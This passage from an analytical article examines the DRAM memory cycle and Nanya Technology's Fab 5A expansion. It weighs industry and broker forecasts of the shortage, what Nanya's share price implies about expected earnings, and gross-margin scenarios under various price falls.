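Having fewer producers has not ended the DRAM cycle so far. In 2015, Jeho Lee predicted that the cycle would eventually disappear, because only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were left at the top and new companies could hardly afford to enter. Nanya's average price then fell by nearly half in 2019, and another slump followed in 2022. Three companies can limit their investment more easily than ten, but prices can still fall when customers cut orders.

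The prediction was more accurate about bankruptcies, as no large DRAM maker has failed since Elpida. It was also based on the assumption that no new companies would enter the market. In 2009, Nam Hyung Kim, an analyst quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Bailouts for memory makers*, had said that when DRAM becomes profitable again, new companies replace those that left, and that a Chinese one would probably appear within five years. CXMT took longer, but it now has about four times Nanya's market share.

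The new supply contracts are harder to judge, because none of the earlier slumps tested five-year agreements with large deposits. Micron's one-year volume agreements didn't prevent its losses in 2023. In the 2008 slump, Hynix stopped buying chips from its Taiwanese partner ProMOS to keep its own factories busy. Customers with too much memory will have a similar reason to stop buying. Nanya's rivals also hold most of the strongest contracts.

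Slow construction is the best of the four arguments, at least for 2027. In 2006 and 2007 manufacturers were moving from 8-inch to 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, and each new process brought large gains. Now they have no larger wafer to move to, and new processes bring smaller gains. In November 三立新聞網 described a brokerage's forecast that the industry's DRAM capacity would grow by only about 15% in 2027. That is compatible with SK hynix's forecast of about 25% growth in memory supplied if new processes add about 9% to the bits on each wafer (1.25 / 1.15).

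Factories were also slow to build in earlier DRAM cycles, which helped cause those cycles. A shortage lasts long enough for every company to start building, and the new factories then open within a year or two of each other. Slow construction makes a glut less likely in 2027 but not in 2029, and a fall in demand could still cause one in either year.

A more solid difference is that Nanya can pay for most of Fab 5A from cash, whereas the companies that failed had borrowed heavily to expand.

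### How long forecasters expect the shortage to last

In March 2026, Pei-Ing Lee forecast that supply would be tightest through the first half of 2027 and that some shortage would continue into 2028. In October he said that Nanya's own capacity would grow little until Fab 5A began contributing at the end of 2027, 林 reported. Lee knows his customers' orders better than any outsider, but he also has to persuade shareholders, customers and possible new investors that the factory is a good idea.

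Nanya's record shows how hard it is even for a DRAM maker to predict when the market will turn. Lien and Chang, in *Total losses at Nanya and Inotera hit historic high*, reported that the company thought DRAM prices had bottomed in 2011. It lost another NT$36 billion in 2012. In mid-2024, according to TechPowerUp, Nanya thought it might return to profit in the third quarter, but it lost NT$1.5 billion that quarter and didn't make a profit until a year later.

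Nanya has also been too cautious. In January 2026 it expected its average price to rise by at least 10% in the first quarter, and possibly by more than 20%, Quartr reported. The price actually rose by more than 70%. Because Nanya predicted recoveries too soon during the slumps and underestimated the boom, its forecast for 2028 deserves much less weight than its forecast for the next quarter or two.

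Memory module makers have been at least as confident. The head of the Taiwanese module maker Apacer said in June that the three largest manufacturers' shift in production was irreversible and that he expected the industry to stay profitable at least through the first half of 2027 (Han, 2026, *Apacer targets industrial memory demand as DDR4 shortages drive profits through 2027*). In July he forecast smaller price rises but severe shortages (Han, 2026, *Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%*). The 70% in that headline presumably refers to the memory left for buyers like Apacer, not to the industry's output.

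Gerry Chen, general manager of the module maker Team Group, expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as manufacturers signed more long-term agreements (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). This is plausible for module makers, which can't buy memory that manufacturers have promised to cloud companies. Like ADATA, though, Apacer and Team Group benefit when customers expect higher prices.

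Chinese chip companies disagreed about the outlook. DIGITIMES's *Ingenic says DRAM foundry capacity strain won't ease until 2H27* (2026) reported that Ingenic, which makes specialised memory and embedded processors, expected no relief before the second half of 2027. Another Chinese memory company, GigaDevice, had recently issued an unusual risk warning. The warning deserves some attention because a company gains little by cautioning its own shareholders during a boom.

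Brokers have less at stake in any one factory, but they earn money when clients trade, and optimistic reports are easier to sell in a rising market. In July KGI thought the shortage could last until 2028 and raised its target for Nanya's shares to NT$720, SETN reported. The November report with the 15% capacity forecast also predicted tight supply until 2028. It favoured Nanya partly because the company was one of the few whose expansion could add revenue in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's statement that Fab 5A will contribute only from the end of that year.

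On 1 December SETN described a more cautious report from a Taiwanese broker. The broker rated Nanya neutral and expected supply to stay tight in 2027, but prices to rise by less each quarter. The two reports disagree less than they seem to, because prices can stay very high after they stop rising. A year of flat prices at the current level would be very good for Nanya, but would disappoint investors who bought the shares expecting further rises of 60% a quarter.

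The latest profit forecasts for Nanya leave little room for DRAM prices to fall. 唐's *狂賺12個股本！南亞科11月營收連13月創高 法人最新目標價一次看* reported that the broker Fubon expected Nanya to earn NT$110.3 a share in 2027, and another broker, Capital, as much as NT$127. Nanya earned NT$25.40 a share in the third quarter of 2026, or NT$101.60 at an annual rate. Fubon's forecast is only 9% higher, so Nanya could meet it without another price surge, but prices would have to hold for most of the year.

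Even near-term forecasts are uncertain. Fubon had expected Nanya's revenue to fall 3% in the fourth quarter of 2026, to NT$129.7 billion. By the end of November, two-thirds of the way through the quarter, Nanya had already reached 72% of that amount. Fubon concluded that prices had probably risen by a double-digit percentage, not the mid-single-digit percentage the market had expected.

Most of these forecasts end in 2027 or 2028, and none covers the period that matters most for Fab 5A, which is due to reach full size in 2030.

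### What the share price can show

Nanya's shares fell NT$45.5 to NT$411 on 3 November 2026, the most that Taiwan's 10% daily limit allows. After the market closed that day, the company reported record revenue for October, according to Newtalk.

Taiwan's main share index lost more than 1,600 points that day, and American chip shares had dropped the night before as investors worried about AI and waited for the midterm elections. The selling centred on memory shares. Nanya's fall is therefore better evidence of fear about AI spending than of any new problem at the company. The limit also makes the closing price less informative, because without it some sellers would probably have accepted less than NT$411.

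The share price itself is more useful than one day's movement. At NT$411, the shares trade at about four times Nanya's annualised third-quarter earnings. Investors usually pay such a low multiple only if they expect profits to drop. If they were willing to pay twelve times earnings they expected to last, NT$411 would imply lasting earnings of about NT$34 a share, a third of the current rate. The multiple of twelve is an assumption, but eight or fifteen would also imply a large drop.

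Investors can be wrong about this. The four customers that bought shares in the spring paid NT$223.9 a share, and even after the fall, the price of NT$411 was 84% higher. Brokers' targets add little, because they tend to follow the market. The highest target 唐 reported in early December was NT$470, far below KGI's NT$720 in July, although Nanya's profits had risen a lot in between.

### What a price fall would do to the gross margin

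In the third quarter of 2026, Nanya's revenue was NT$133.65 billion and its cost of goods sold was NT$19.17 billion. If its selling prices halved while shipments and costs stayed the same, revenue would be NT$66.8 billion and the gross margin about 71%. If prices fell 70%, revenue would be NT$40.1 billion and the margin about 52%. Prices would have to fall almost 86% before the existing factory made a gross loss.

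Fab 5A makes the company somewhat more vulnerable. At full size on the 1b process, it would produce about one and a half times Nanya's current output. It would add NT$13.5 billion of depreciation a quarter if its machines last eight years, or NT$21 billion if they last five. The table assumes that the new factory's other costs per bit match the existing factory's and that Nanya can sell everything it makes.

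| Fall from the Q3 2026 price | Existing factory only | With Fab 5A, machines last 8 years | With Fab 5A, machines last 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| 50%, about the same as in 2019 | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| 70% | 52% | 43% | 36% |
| 75%, like the 1-gigabit chip in 2008 | 43% | 32% | 23% |
| 90%, back to mid-2025 | −43% | −71% | −93% |

Nanya could easily withstand a drop in DRAM prices like that of 2019, and even one like that of 2008 would leave it with a positive gross margin. But its DRAM prices have risen about tenfold since mid-2025, so they could fall unusually far. Some of the fall may come without a slump, because memory gets cheaper as manufacturing processes improve. Jeho Lee cites an early 4-megabit chip whose price fell from about US$40 to US$2 within four years. Progress is slower now, but a 50% drop between 2026 and 2030 would not be unusual.

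If Nanya could fill only half of the new factory, the margin would fall about as much as if it wrote off the machines over five years instead of eight. Costs would not stay constant either. Employee bonuses would shrink along with profits, but Nanya would have to write down any inventory worth less than it cost to make, as it did in the third quarter of 2012, when it took an inventory loss of NT$3.46 billion.

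The company as a whole can also have a positive margin while the new factory earns a poor return. At half the third-quarter price, Fab 5A would make a gross profit of roughly NT$250 billion a year, assuming its machines last eight years, and would earn back its NT$480 billion cost in about two years. At 25% of the third-quarter price, it would make about NT$49 billion a year, or 10% of its cost, before research, selling costs and tax.

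At a fifth of the price, Fab 5A would barely cover its production costs. Nanya charged about that much in the last quarter of 2025, when prices had already been rising for months and its old, largely paid-for factory earned a gross margin of 49%. If other costs per bit also returned to their level in that quarter, Fab 5A's margin would be about 25%.
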